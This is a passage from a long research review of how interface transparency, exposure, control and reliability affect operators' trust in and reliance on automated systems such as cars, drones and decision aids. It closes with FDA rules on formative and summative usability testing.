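The study cannot show what caused the rise in trust. It had no comparison group that watched the rides without the overlay, so the smooth driving alone might have raised trust just as much. Everyone saw the videos in the same order, and the third day's rides may have looked easier. Jansen and colleagues also excluded people who missed two days in a row, and those who stayed may have been the ones whose trust was growing.

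Jansen and colleagues suggest that seeing the software's uncertainty helped people match their expectations to what the car could do. However, they did not compare trust with capability, and one of their results is evidence against this suggestion. After some initial scepticism, participants agreed more strongly that the car recognised all pedestrians perfectly in every situation, which was never true.

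For a team that refines interfaces, the size of the rise matters more than the lack of a comparison group. When Colley and colleagues kept optimising a display over three days, trust rose by about 0.4 points. That is slightly less than the rise here, where nothing was redesigned, although trust in their study started higher and had less room to rise. Exposure could also explain part of the gain in OptiCarVis.

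An exposure effect may be a reasonable response by the operator. Suppose a pilot expects 70% of proposed routes to be sound, and holds that belief about as firmly as if they had seen seven sound routes out of ten. If the next six routes are all sound, the pilot has in effect seen 13 sound routes out of 16 and should expect about 81% to be sound. This new belief is more accurate if the software is right 80% of the time, but too high if the software is right 70% of the time and the pilot has had a lucky run.

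Trust does not always rise with exposure. Jansen and colleagues cite *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour During Highly-Automated Driving* (Large, Burnett and colleagues, 2017), in which trust stayed stable over five days. But the study had only six drivers, too few to tell a stable average from a moderate rise, and their ratings were consistently high, which left little room for an increase.

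A later experiment with 49 drivers did find an increase. In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour in Level 3 Automated Vehicles*, Large, Burnett and colleagues had each driver make a 30-minute simulated commute on five consecutive days. The car drove itself for about 20 minutes of each trip, and each driver kept the same interface all week. Trust started at 5.4 out of 7 and generally increased. The researchers conclude that it was significantly higher at the end of the week than at the start, but they list significant differences only between Tuesday and the three days after it, not between Monday and Friday.

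On the fourth day, the car encountered bad weather and gave drivers ten seconds to take over, without the usual warning a minute ahead. Trust did not fall that day or the next. This is weak evidence that trust survives failures, because the car had detected its limit and alerted drivers in time. A car that drifted off the road without warning would be a much harder test.

Drivers' behaviour also changed during the week. They spent about a third of the automated drive looking at the road on Monday and less than a fifth on Friday. After taking back control on Monday, they drifted an average of more than two metres from the centre of the lane, but on Thursday and Friday they stayed within it. If Large and colleagues had introduced a new interface on Thursday, they could easily have credited it with both the steadier driving and the extra trust.

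### Control over the system and a part in its design

Operators who return for another round have often influenced what they see. The most relevant experiments on whether such influence makes people more accepting come from forecasting. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. People often avoided the algorithm even after seeing it outperform the human.

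Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then looked for a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). In the first of three experiments, they asked 288 people to predict how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test. Participants knew they had access to a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most had to decide in advance whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. Among those who chose the model, some had to accept its forecasts unchanged, some could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and some could overrule 10 of the 20.

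A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted change. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021) later repeated the basic comparison with 157 students in Germany who forecast a share price. Some could adjust the computer's forecast by up to €5, when the average price was about €100.

| Experiment | Chose the algorithm when they could not change it | Chose it when they could adjust its forecasts |
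|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first experiment | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles), 73% (any 10 of the 20) |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second experiment | 47% | 71% (by up to 10), 71% (by up to 5), 68% (by up to 2) |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | 44% | 69% (by up to €5) |

The effect is large, and it also appeared with a different task in a different country. People seem to want some control but not necessarily much, since almost as many chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by at most 2 percentiles as when the limit was 10. They also earned more when they could make adjustments, because more of them used the model, which forecast better than they did. The adjustments themselves did not improve the forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that the option to adjust had a similar effect when the forecasts came from another person, so the preference is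 not specific to machines.

These experiments measured reliance, meaning whether people chose to use an algorithm, and people chose before seeing how it performed. The third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues came closer to the situation of a returning operator. Its 818 participants made ten forecasts under a rule the researchers assigned, learned how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. Among those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% now chose to follow it without changes, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to follow it.

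People who could adjust the forecasts were also clearly more satisfied with the process, though not significantly more confident that it had performed well. They did have more confidence in the model relative to themselves. But people forced to follow the model had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not learned how wrong they could be. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to that group's preference for its own judgement.

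This evidence does not directly show that operators trust an interface more because they helped to design it. The participants changed the algorithm's output but not how it worked. A drone pilot has similar control if the screen lets them shift the proposed heading by a few degrees, a feature that every future pilot would also have. But a pilot who suggested a new symbol in the first round helped to design the interface, which later pilots will not have done.

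In a study by Gubaydullina and colleagues, one group of participants could not change the computer's forecasts. If they chose to use the computer, though, they could decide once how much weight it gave to investors' mood, picking from four settings. In this group, 58% chose the computer, compared with 44% of those who had no influence, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.144).

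Gubaydullina and colleagues' experiment was too small to establish their conclusion that influence on the results reduces aversion more effectively than influence on the design. With about 50 people in each group, the 95% interval for the effect of design influence runs from roughly −5 to +33 percentage points. The difference between the two kinds of influence, 69% against 58%, could easily be due to chance. Participants also knew that investors' mood mattered less than the other factors in the forecast, and they made their choice when they had only been promised influence. Operators who have spent two days arguing for a change and then see it on the screen may feel quite differently.

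A team could test whether pilots trust a screen more because they feel they helped design it. The team would collect comments from every pilot but use only those from a randomly chosen half for the redesign. All the pilots would rate the same new screen after the same amount of practice. If the chosen half trusted it more, the reason might be that feeling, or it might be that the screen suited them better. It is therefore simpler to check the result with newcomers, who had no part in the design.

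### Reliability and the order of successes and failures

Even when the screen stays the same, trust depends heavily on how well the system has been working, and possibly on when it worked well. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) had 80 people search a hidden grid of 49 circles for odd ones, alongside an automated searcher. Each trial lasted 20 seconds, too short for a participant to check every circle alone. Afterwards, the searcher reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the odd circles it had found, depending on the searcher's colour. Participants had to learn from experience which colours to rely on.

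Participants rated their trust after each of 63 trials, and the researchers rescaled each person's ratings to run from 0 (their lowest) to 1 (their highest). The quality of the searchers varied from trial to trial for one group and stayed the same for 21 trials at a time for the other.

| Share of finds reported | Mean trust, quality changing between trials | Mean trust, quality changing between blocks |
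|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Trust in the best searcher was therefore about 0.35 higher than trust in the worst, a third of each person's range, with no change to the display. A team that improves both its software and its display between rounds should expect much of any rise in trust to come from the software.

Dekarske and colleagues then tested whether earlier trials helped to predict trust in the current one. In the group with rapid changes, a model based only on the searcher's current quality had a typical error of 0.097. Adding information from previous trials cut this to 0.067. In the other group, the error fell from 0.062 to 0.048. Trust apparently depended on earlier trials as well as the current searcher. However, a model fitted to one group did little or nothing to improve predictions for the other. Everyone in a group also encountered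 the searchers in the same order, so some of the apparent effect of memory may come from that order.

The experiment did not compare a good start with a bad one, but there is some reason to expect a difference. About a third of the people supervising a robot swarm in Williams and colleagues' study lost trust quickly and regained it slowly. In an invented example of this pattern, a pilot's trust starts at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each sound route closes a tenth of the gap between the pilot's current trust and 1, and each bad route removes 40% of the pilot's current trust. After the same eight sound routes and two bad ones, trust ends at 0.65 if the bad routes come first and at 0.28 if they come last.

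In this example, the latest experiences count most, but the first ones could also matter more. A pilot who gets two bad routes at the start may stop looking at the proposals and never see the eight good ones, much as the paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers.

Because early versions contain most of the faults, operators who stay with a project tend to see the system fail first and work later. They may trust it more than a newcomer would, because they have seen it improve, or less, because they remember the early failures. In either case, their ratings are a poor guide to how new operators will respond to the final version.

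### An experiment that isolates the redesign

To find out what the new screen contributed to the rise in trust, the team needs to keep the old one in use. In the second round, it can randomly assign half of the returning pilots to the new version and the rest to the old, so that both halves have the same amount of practice. The team should also recruit newcomers and randomly divide them between the two versions, without telling them which is which.

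The automation has to be the same for everyone. If engineers have improved the avoidance software, it should run behind both screens, so that the team learns what the new display adds to it. Even if the new screen shows something that only the new software can calculate, such as the radar's uncertainty, the old screen can leave it out.

The failures should also be the same and come at the same points. If each proposed route has a one-in-ten chance of being bad, about 12% of pilots will see no bad routes among 20, and about 13% will see four or more. People can turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, so these differences could outweigh the effect of a new symbol. The team should therefore plan the number and positions of the bad routes. It can also move them earlier for half of the pilots in each group to find out whether the order matters.

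However, pilots may notice more failures with a better screen, because it can show bad routes that the old one hid. Their trust may then fall for good reason. Kraus et al. examined the effects of both greater transparency and malfunctions in driving-simulator studies.

Suppose a team follows this plan with 80 pilots, 20 in each group, who rate their trust from 1 to 7. The figures are invented.

| Group | First round, old version | Second round | Change |
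|---|---|---|---|
| Returning pilots who keep the old version | 4.6 | 5.1 | +0.5 |
| Returning pilots who switch to the new version | 4.6 | 5.3 | +0.7 |
| Newcomers with the old version | – | 4.6 | – |
| Newcomers with the new version | – | 4.8 | – |

Without the pilots who kept the old version, the team would have reported that the redesign raised trust by 0.7 points. But trust rose by 0.5 with no redesign, so the new version can take credit for at most

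0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 points

This calculation assumes that the two groups of returning pilots were alike at the start, which random assignment makes likely but does not guarantee. It also assumes that both groups had the same software, training and failures in the second round, that practice would have raised trust equally in both, and that nobody dropped out because of the version they had.

Saying "at most" also assumes that any remaining bias favours the new version. This is plausible, because pilots who know they have the improved screen may expect to like it, and some may recognise their own ideas in it. But returning pilots also have to unlearn the old layout, which could hide part of the benefit. The newcomers help to settle this, since they have nothing to unlearn and no stake in the design. In the example, their trust is also 0.2 points higher with the new version. If it had been the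 same with both versions, the team should have suspected that the returning pilots were responding to novelty or to their own part in the design.

The newcomers given the old version rate it at 4.6, the same as the first pilots did in the first round, so the 0.5-point rise among those who kept it probably reflects experience. If the newcomers had rated it at 4.9, about 0.3 points of that rise would have come from changes in the test itself. For example, NASA improved its pilot training between simulations, which could have raised trust among people who had never seen the system.

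All of these figures are also subject to chance. If individual changes in trust have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the 95% interval for the 0.2-point effect runs from about −0.3 to +0.7. That range includes both no effect and the full effect the team first attributed to the redesign. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2 points, the team would need about 250 returning pilots in each group, far more than most drone projects could recruit.

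A study needs fewer pilots if each one uses both versions, with half starting on the old version and half on the new. Each pilot in NASA's last comparison of guidance displays, for example, flew with all four. If the difference between a pilot's two ratings also has a standard deviation of 0.8, about 125 pilots would be enough in total. But what pilots learn from one version affects how they judge the other, so the newcomers' first ratings still matter. With only 20 pilots, a team can look for large effects and ask pilots why their trust changed, but it cannot tell a redesign that adds 0.2 points from one that adds nothing.

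## Whether an interface that earns more trust leads to better reliance

A team that shows its new screen raises pilots' trust must still decide whether the increase is desirable. Many designers treat higher trust as the purpose of refinement. The optimiser in OptiCarVis chose displays partly for their trust ratings, and experimenters often predict that a better display will be trusted more. Others hold that a good change may lower trust, as it did among the drivers who took control sooner once they could see the automation's uncertainty. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) follows Lee and See in arguing that more trust is not always better, because people must remain able to monitor, question or reject what the automation does.

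The dispute is about whether trust ratings predict reliance. If operators who rate a system more highly also rely on it more, a rise in the rating is an early sign of a change in behaviour, for better or worse. Otherwise, the rise may have no practical effect. Few of the many studies of trust also measure reliance, so the evidence is limited. Most of it concerns transparency, because designers usually try to earn trust by explaining the system.

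### Three levels of transparency

A 2014 model by Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory is the standard account of what a transparent interface should show. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) explains the model's three levels, which follow Endsley's levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and projecting). The drone examples are invented.

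| Level | What the interface shows | On the drone pilot's screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing: its state, goals and current plan | The drone will turn right to a heading of 120 degrees |
| 2 | Why: its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account | A left turn would keep the drone in front of the other aircraft |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | Closest approach in 90 seconds, at 1.5 nautical miles, give or take 0.4 |

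Designers can use the model to check whether they have left something out, but it gives no reason to expect each level to add trust. The third level could easily reduce trust, since a pilot who learns that the closest approach might be only 1.1 miles has good reason to be wary.

Some researchers use "transparency" to mean the user's feeling of understanding rather than what the screen displays. A later search-and-rescue experiment showed that the two do not always correspond.

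### The Army's test of the three levels

Boyce and colleagues built one display for each level. Forty-five students, 15 per display, watched a simulated ground robot travel with a squad of soldiers through six scenarios. The simplest display had four icons for the robot's sensing, battery, mechanical condition and communications, and each icon turned from green to yellow or red as that resource got worse. The next display added coloured zones on the map to show what caused these changes, such as rough terrain or enemy jamming. The fullest display also marked how certain each zone was and forecast the state of the four resources at the end of the route.

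Before and after the scenarios, participants rated their trust on 11 statements adapted from the Air Force questionnaire, for a total score between 11 and 77. During each scenario, they answered questions about what was happening.

| | Status only | Status and reasons | Status, reasons and forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Trust after | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Score on questions that all groups could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |
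| Score on why a resource had fallen | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38 | 37 | 41 |

Trust rose only in the group that saw status and reasons. The change in trust differed significantly between the displays (p = 0.045), but no pairwise comparison was significant, and a second questionnaire about trust in robots showed no such difference. Boyce and colleagues conclude that straightforward displays increased trust. That is a generous reading of a 3.5-point rise among 15 people, especially as the group with the fullest display started higher and finished at almost the same level.

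As expected, people who could see the hazard zones usually knew why a resource had fallen, while the others usually didn't. The groups scored about the same on questions that could be answered from any of the three displays, and their workload did not differ significantly.

The forecasts and uncertainty markings seem to have had little effect because people ignored them. When Boyce and colleagues asked which parts of the display had been useful, 12 of the 15 people with the fullest display named the icons for current status, and nobody named the forecasts or the uncertainty markings. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people respond to uncertainty once they take it in.

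The study also cannot show how trust relates to reliance, because participants could not steer the robot, overrule it or choose whether to take its advice. Their performance consisted only of their answers to questions. The robot behaved the same way whichever display they watched, and nobody compared their trust with how well it did.

### Army pilots and an assistant that takes over tasks

A later Army study did record behaviour. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours did four jobs at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, retuning radios, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing the fuel in two tanks. When a model's estimate of the pilot's workload crossed a threshold, automation could take over any of these jobs, with a target score of 80% (85% for the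 moving circle).

Each pilot worked for ten minutes under each of four conditions, which combined a transparent or opaque display with voluntary or forced handovers. The opaque display showed only the switches. The transparent display added a panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching automation on or off, and let the pilot partly adjust how the system made its decisions. In the voluntary conditions, a switch changed colour to suggest a handover, and the pilot decided whether to make it. In the forced conditions, the system moved jobs between the pilot and the automation by itself.

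| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system's performance (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.14 | 4.03 | 4.24 |
| Gaze on the fuel job while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
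| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handover increases trust but transparency does not. They base this on a combined measure of trust ratings, use of the automation and eye movements, which differed significantly between voluntary and forced handover (p = 0.002) but not between the displays (p = 0.098). Taken separately, neither the trust ratings nor how long pilots left jobs to the automation differed significantly in either comparison. Pilots did look at the fuel job while it was automated about twice as much under forced handover as under voluntary handover, and this was the only individual measure that differed significantly.

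This extra looking, which Vogl and colleagues treat as distrust, could equally be prudence. A pilot who may get the fuel job back at any moment has good reason to know the state of the tanks, and automation with a target of 80% is worth checking. Vogl and colleagues also write that voluntary handover improved the calibration of reliance, but they did not test whether pilots handed over the jobs that the automation would have done better. In the voluntary conditions, pilots left jobs to the automation only about 9% to 15% of the time. The pilots' average scores on the radio job were 62 and 77, below the automation's target, so they may have relied on it too little.

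The findings on workload and situation awareness are harder to accept. Vogl and colleagues report that transparent displays increased workload, mainly by making multitasking less efficient, and that opaque displays improved both comprehension and projection. Their averages support only the claim about comprehension. Once the reversed scoring in their table is undone, pilots were more efficient with the transparent display and slightly better at catching the warning lights. They also did much better on projection with it, and their self-reported workload was nearly the same with both displays. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, but either the averages or the interpretation must be wrong, so this study is not a good reason to remove explanations from a display.

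The evidence that voluntary handover improves comprehension is clearer, since both the averages and the tests support it. But one of the questions asked which jobs had been automated in the previous round, and people more easily remember a switch they pressed themselves. Asking for consent also adds effort to routine use, although it preserves oversight, according to the study of medication support.

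### How much detail helps in search and rescue

In *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design*, Wang (2023) measured trust, understanding and compliance in the same experiments. In one experiment, 25 students sent four search teams to different parts of a wilderness area, guided by a computer model of where a lost person might be. They used four displays in turn. The least detailed showed rings around the person's last known location. Another shaded each search segment by the probability that the person was there, a third showed a finer heat map, and the most detailed showed the individual paths the model had simulated.

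Median trust was 3.33 out of 7 with the rings, 5.00 with the shaded segments, 5.17 with the heat map and 5.33 with the simulated paths. Only the rings differed significantly from the rest, so a moderate amount of detail produced nearly as much trust as the most detailed display. Ratings of understanding peaked at 5.8 with the heat map and fell to 5.0 with the simulated paths, although the paths revealed the most about how the model worked. Participants also took about a third longer per round with the paths than with the heat map.

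Compliance appeared to rise with trust, but the low compliance when participants saw the rings is better evidence of missing information than of low trust. Wang scored each choice of segment by dividing its probability by that of the most likely segment still available, so following the model exactly would score 1. The median was 0.27 with the rings, 0.72 with the heat map and 0.69 with the paths. The rings did not show which segment was most likely, so even a participant who trusted the model completely could not have followed it closely.

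The other experiment avoided this problem because every display gave the same kind of recommendation. Thirty-eight people supervised a search drone. Software recommended how high the drone should fly, and when the drone found an object, the system identified it as a clue, a distraction or the missing person. Participants could accept or change the recommended height, and could accept an identification or take a small penalty for a closer look. The most detailed display explained how the terrain and the missing person's likely location had affected the drone's height.

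| | Least detail | Middle | Most detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.76 | 4.83 | 5.45 |
| Recommended height accepted | 79% | 74% | 83% |
| Identification accepted without a closer look | 46% | 45% | 50% |

Trust was significantly higher with the most detail, but neither kind of compliance changed significantly, nor did participants' task scores. With 38 people, Wang could have missed a small effect on compliance, though the effect on trust was clear.

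One likely reason is that the penalties gave people little cause to act on their trust. They lost between 5 and 15 points for a closer look but 100 for sending out a rescue team after mistaking an object for the missing person, so even someone who trusted the drone might sensibly check. A team that sees trust rise without any change in behaviour should ask whether the task left room for behaviour to change.

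More detail did not always increase trust either. Participants also rated their trust after every object, and in the last few searches these ratings were significantly lower with the middle display than with the sparsest one. Wang also tried a display that adjusted its detail to the participant's latest trust rating. Participants trusted it less overall than the most detailed display, but compliance did not differ significantly between the two.

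### Showing uncertainty

If a system shows when it is unsure, people should be able to trust it more in some cases and less in others. The benefit depends on whether they adjust their trust case by case or just become more cautious, or more confident, about everything.

Showing a system's uncertainty can raise or lower the trust people say they have in it. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) tested an automated car that showed pedestrians how confident it was, and people trusted the car more when it displayed high confidence. In interviews, 12 participants said they would trust a car more if it communicated its uncertainty, and one of them took this as a sign of honesty. Eight said they would trust it less. Another four said their trust would increase only if the displayed confidence was high, which is the most useful of the three responses for a pedestrian about to cross.

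The evidence on reliance is also mixed. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which people accepted recommendations more often when the system showed a high confidence score than a low one. It also cites research in which hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. Explanations increased confidence and helped people accept correct advice, but did not help them reject incorrect advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people check language models' answers, adds that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can increase trust even when the source gives weak support.

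The medical-question experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues shows in detail how a general shift differs from better discrimination. Each participant answered eight questions with help from a language model that was right on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red. The table gives the estimated acceptance rates and the d′ calculated from them.

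| Uncertainty shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Confidence in the model (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 0.90 | 3.58 |
| For the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 0.60 | 3.50 |
| For each step | 82% | 52% | 0.87 | 3.44 |
| For each word | 89% | 57% | 1.02 | 3.62 |

Shading the words significantly increased agreement with the model, by about six percentage points whether its answers were right or wrong. The differences in d′ look larger than they are, because Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant change in how strongly agreement depended on whether the model was right. None of the displays improved accuracy.

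Here reliance changed while stated trust stayed almost the same, the reverse of the result in Wang's drone search. One group agreed with the model more often and another checked outside sources less, but confidence in the model did not differ significantly between the groups. A design team using only ratings would have missed both changes.

The uncertainty estimates were part of the problem. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used typical estimates, which are often overconfident about wrong answers. If a wrong answer comes with the same low uncertainty as a right one, no colour or layout can help a reader tell them apart. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the estimates that language models now produce, but it shows little about what people could do with better ones.

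### Admitting the system's limits

Designers can also tell people about a system's limits before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants judged 15 predictions by an AI system that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Every prediction came with a cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that influenced the result.

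The introduction varied by group. One group saw no examples. Others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a great deal, even though the skin was the same.

Trust ratings for individual predictions differed significantly between people who had learned about these limits and people who had seen no examples. Scores on a general trust questionnaire did not, after Ventura and colleagues adjusted for differences such as people's general tendency to trust AI. A questionnaire at the end of a session may therefore miss an effect that shows up in ratings of single cases. The examples, rather than the demonstration of limits, may account for much of the difference in ratings, because the group that saw one example of each kind did not differ significantly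 from the group that also saw the limits.

The predictions people saw mattered far more than the introduction. Ventura and colleagues gave each participant one of five sets of cases and compared their trust ratings with measures of the system's performance, such as its accuracy. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between case-by-case trust and performance, and the introduction added about 3%. Part of the 31% is unavoidable because performance differed between sets. Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which may be too few for people to learn from.

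This experiment did not measure reliance. Participants gave ratings on sliders but never had to decide whether to see a doctor or ignore a prediction. Their ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were also highly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so all three may have measured the same thing. For a drone team, the experiment suggests only that a warning in the training course is unlikely to make up for a misleading run of good or bad routes in the simulator.

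### The case against making trust the aim

All these experiments assume that advice is right or wrong and that the user's job is to tell which. Benk and Sokol argue that this picture of a decision is too narrow. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. A decision aid correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The aid deserved the hiker's trust on the question it answered, but the hiker might have done better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or call somebody with more experience.

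Benk and Sokol borrow the distinction between small-world and large-world problems from decision theory. In a small-world problem, people can list the options, the possible states of the world and the consequences, and can at least in principle find out the probabilities. In a large-world problem they can't, and they may not even be sure what they want. Calibration requires a small-world problem, and even a small-world problem can stop being one if an AI adviser changes the user's goals or preferences during the conversation. Benk and Sokol think that many experimenters turn large-world problems into small ones, without saying so, in order to measure trust, and so leave out the hardest part, working out what the problem is.

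Benk and Sokol also separate three layers of decision. The hiker must choose a path, choose a way of choosing, and settle which goals and options matter. Following a machine's advice is delegation, which is one way of choosing. Others include applying a rule and taking a small, reversible step. Measuring whether the machine's advice deserves to be followed leaves out these alternatives. They would like AI systems to help with more than the choice of path, for instance by helping people identify their goals before recommending anything.

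The best reply comes from researchers who want to define calibration more strictly. Benk and Sokol cite a 2024 framework by Guo and colleagues, which treats reliance as a problem in statistical decision theory. If experimenters specify the value of each outcome and the information participants have, they can calculate the best possible decision and measure how far participants fall short of it. Hullman and colleagues argued in 2025 that many experiments define the decision too vaguely for anyone to tell whether participants decided badly. On this view, researchers should improve unclear trust experiments by defining the decision problem more clearly, because dropping calibration would leave designers unable to show that one interface is better than another.

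Benk and Sokol answer that such a framework works only once the hard part of the decision is over. They are right, but their own standard is hard to apply. They would judge a decision by how well its structure reflected the person's goals and whether the strategy was suitable. They admit that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success, however sound the reasoning. A team testing two versions of a display with 20 pilots could hardly score either version this way.

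Avoiding other aircraft is mostly a small-world problem, so for the drone pilot the critique applies only in unusual cases. Suppose the drone is carrying medicine to a casualty, and the software proposes a safe detour that would leave too little fuel to reach them. A pilot who rejects the detour may be making a good decision, but it will be logged as wrongly rejecting a correct recommendation. The team should record such cases separately, with the pilot's reason. If they are common, pilots need a control for telling the software what has become important. With a software agent that drafts plans, such cases may be the majority.

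### When trust rises but discrimination does not

Suppose a new version of the pilot's screen raises average trust from 4.6 to 5.1, but pilots are no better at telling sound routes from bad ones. The team should next check how often pilots accept each kind of route. If that has not changed, the only improvement the team can demonstrate is in pilots' opinion of the system. The new version might still be worth keeping because it is quicker to read, but the team should check the logs for a drop in monitoring like the one in the medical experiment.

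If pilots now accept more routes, the change may be good or bad. Say they used to accept 70% of sound routes and 30% of bad ones, and now accept 80% and 40%. They can tell sound routes from bad ones about as well as before. As in the earlier two-version example, accepting a bad route does five times as much harm as rejecting a sound one.

| Share of routes that are bad | Extra sound routes accepted, per 100 routes | Extra bad routes accepted, per 100 routes | Effect on total harm |
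|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 0.5 | Falls by 9.5 − 2.5 = 7 units |
| 20% | 8 | 2 | Rises by 10 − 8 = 2 units |

The same rise in trust therefore helps when the software is better and does harm when it is worse. The benefit and harm balance when one route in six is bad. If the real share is likely to be higher, the team should go back to the old version, however much pilots like the new one. If it is lower, the team can adopt the new version to reduce excessive caution, but should not claim that it helps pilots catch errors.

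To improve discrimination, the team has to find out where the useful information gets lost. Engineers can first check, without any pilots, whether the displayed uncertainty is higher for bad routes than for sound ones. If it isn't, they need a better estimate, or they could show evidence that pilots can judge for themselves, such as the raw radar track. If the estimate is good but pilots overlook it, as most people overlooked the robot's forecasts, the designers should move it next to the button that accepts the route. If pilots notice it and still misjudge the routes, they probably need practice with prompt feedback on which routes were bad.

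Sometimes the interface cannot help pilots spot a bad route, because the radar error that produced it also makes it look safe on every display. More trust is particularly dangerous in these cases, but asking pilots to be more suspicious would make them reject many sound routes for each bad one they caught. The team should stop relying on pilots to catch that fault and add a second sensor or an independent software check.

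## When to stop changing the interface

Even a team that believes in refinement has to freeze its interface at some point, or stop changing it, so that the design can be validated, taught and put into service. If designers test the sixth version of a drone pilot's screen and then move one alert, they can argue that the test results still apply, but they could be wrong. The US Census Bureau's team would probably have made the same argument about the window that hid its search results. Instructors and safety assessors have a similar problem, because a course or a hazard analysis describes one version of the interface.

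If a team freezes the interface too early, operators receive a system with faults that another round of refinement would have revealed. But if the team continues after the gains have become small, it spends money on minor improvements while operators wait for a better system than the one they have.

### Formative and summative tests

A formative test helps designers decide what to change, while a summative test evaluates the finished design. The two can use the same simulator and scenarios, but they need different participants and rules.

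The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, clearly separates formative from summative testing. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the FDA calls summative testing human factors validation. The guidance covers devices from defibrillators to home dialysis machines, many of which choose no actions of their own, but its reasoning also applies to autonomous systems.

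| | Formative evaluation | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| What people use | A mock-up or prototype, often of one part | The final interface, with its final labels and training |
| Who takes part | Anyone useful, including company employees | Intended users, at least 15 from each distinct group, and almost never employees |
| Tasks | Those the designers are unsure about | Every task in which an error could cause serious harm |
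| Thinking aloud | Allowed | Not allowed, because people don't normally work that way |
| Purpose | To find out what to change | To find out whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

If a manufacturer skips formative testing and validation then reveals design flaws, the FDA treats the validation as a formative test, so the manufacturer has to fix the flaws and validate again. The FDA also does not accept a promise to correct a dangerous flaw in the next version, and it accepts extra training as a remedy only if new data show that the training works.

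Test participants have to receive training similar to what real users will get, and some time should pass between the training and the test, because people forget. An hour may be enough for some devices, while others need a day or more. If a drone team briefs its pilots at nine and tests them at ten, good results may reflect short-term memory of the briefing.

Fifteen participants are too few to show that errors are rare. If all 15 perform a task correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to analyse the results qualitatively, tracing every error and near miss to its cause and considering how much harm it could do. It also gives more weight to severity than to probability, on the grounds that nobody can estimate the probability of a use error well. This makes sense for a small test, in which even one pilot confusing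 "accept" with "reject" is a warning.

### The rules now in force for devices and control rooms

In August, the FDA replaced its 2016 guidance with *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, the revision updates the definitions, shortens the section on documentation and deletes a sample report, but leaves the process largely the same. Emergo by UL, another consultancy, also says in *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA's main expectations for validation have not changed.

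The more consequential change concerns when a manufacturer has to send validation data to the FDA. A separate guidance document, which the FDA put into effect on 1 August 2026, sets out a series of questions. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, explains them:

1. Is this a modification of an existing device?
2. If so, does it change the interface, the users, the uses, the environment, the training or the labels?
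3. Does it create or affect a task in which an error could cause serious harm?
4. If so, do the interface's history, its complexity and the existing protections still leave a need for validation data?

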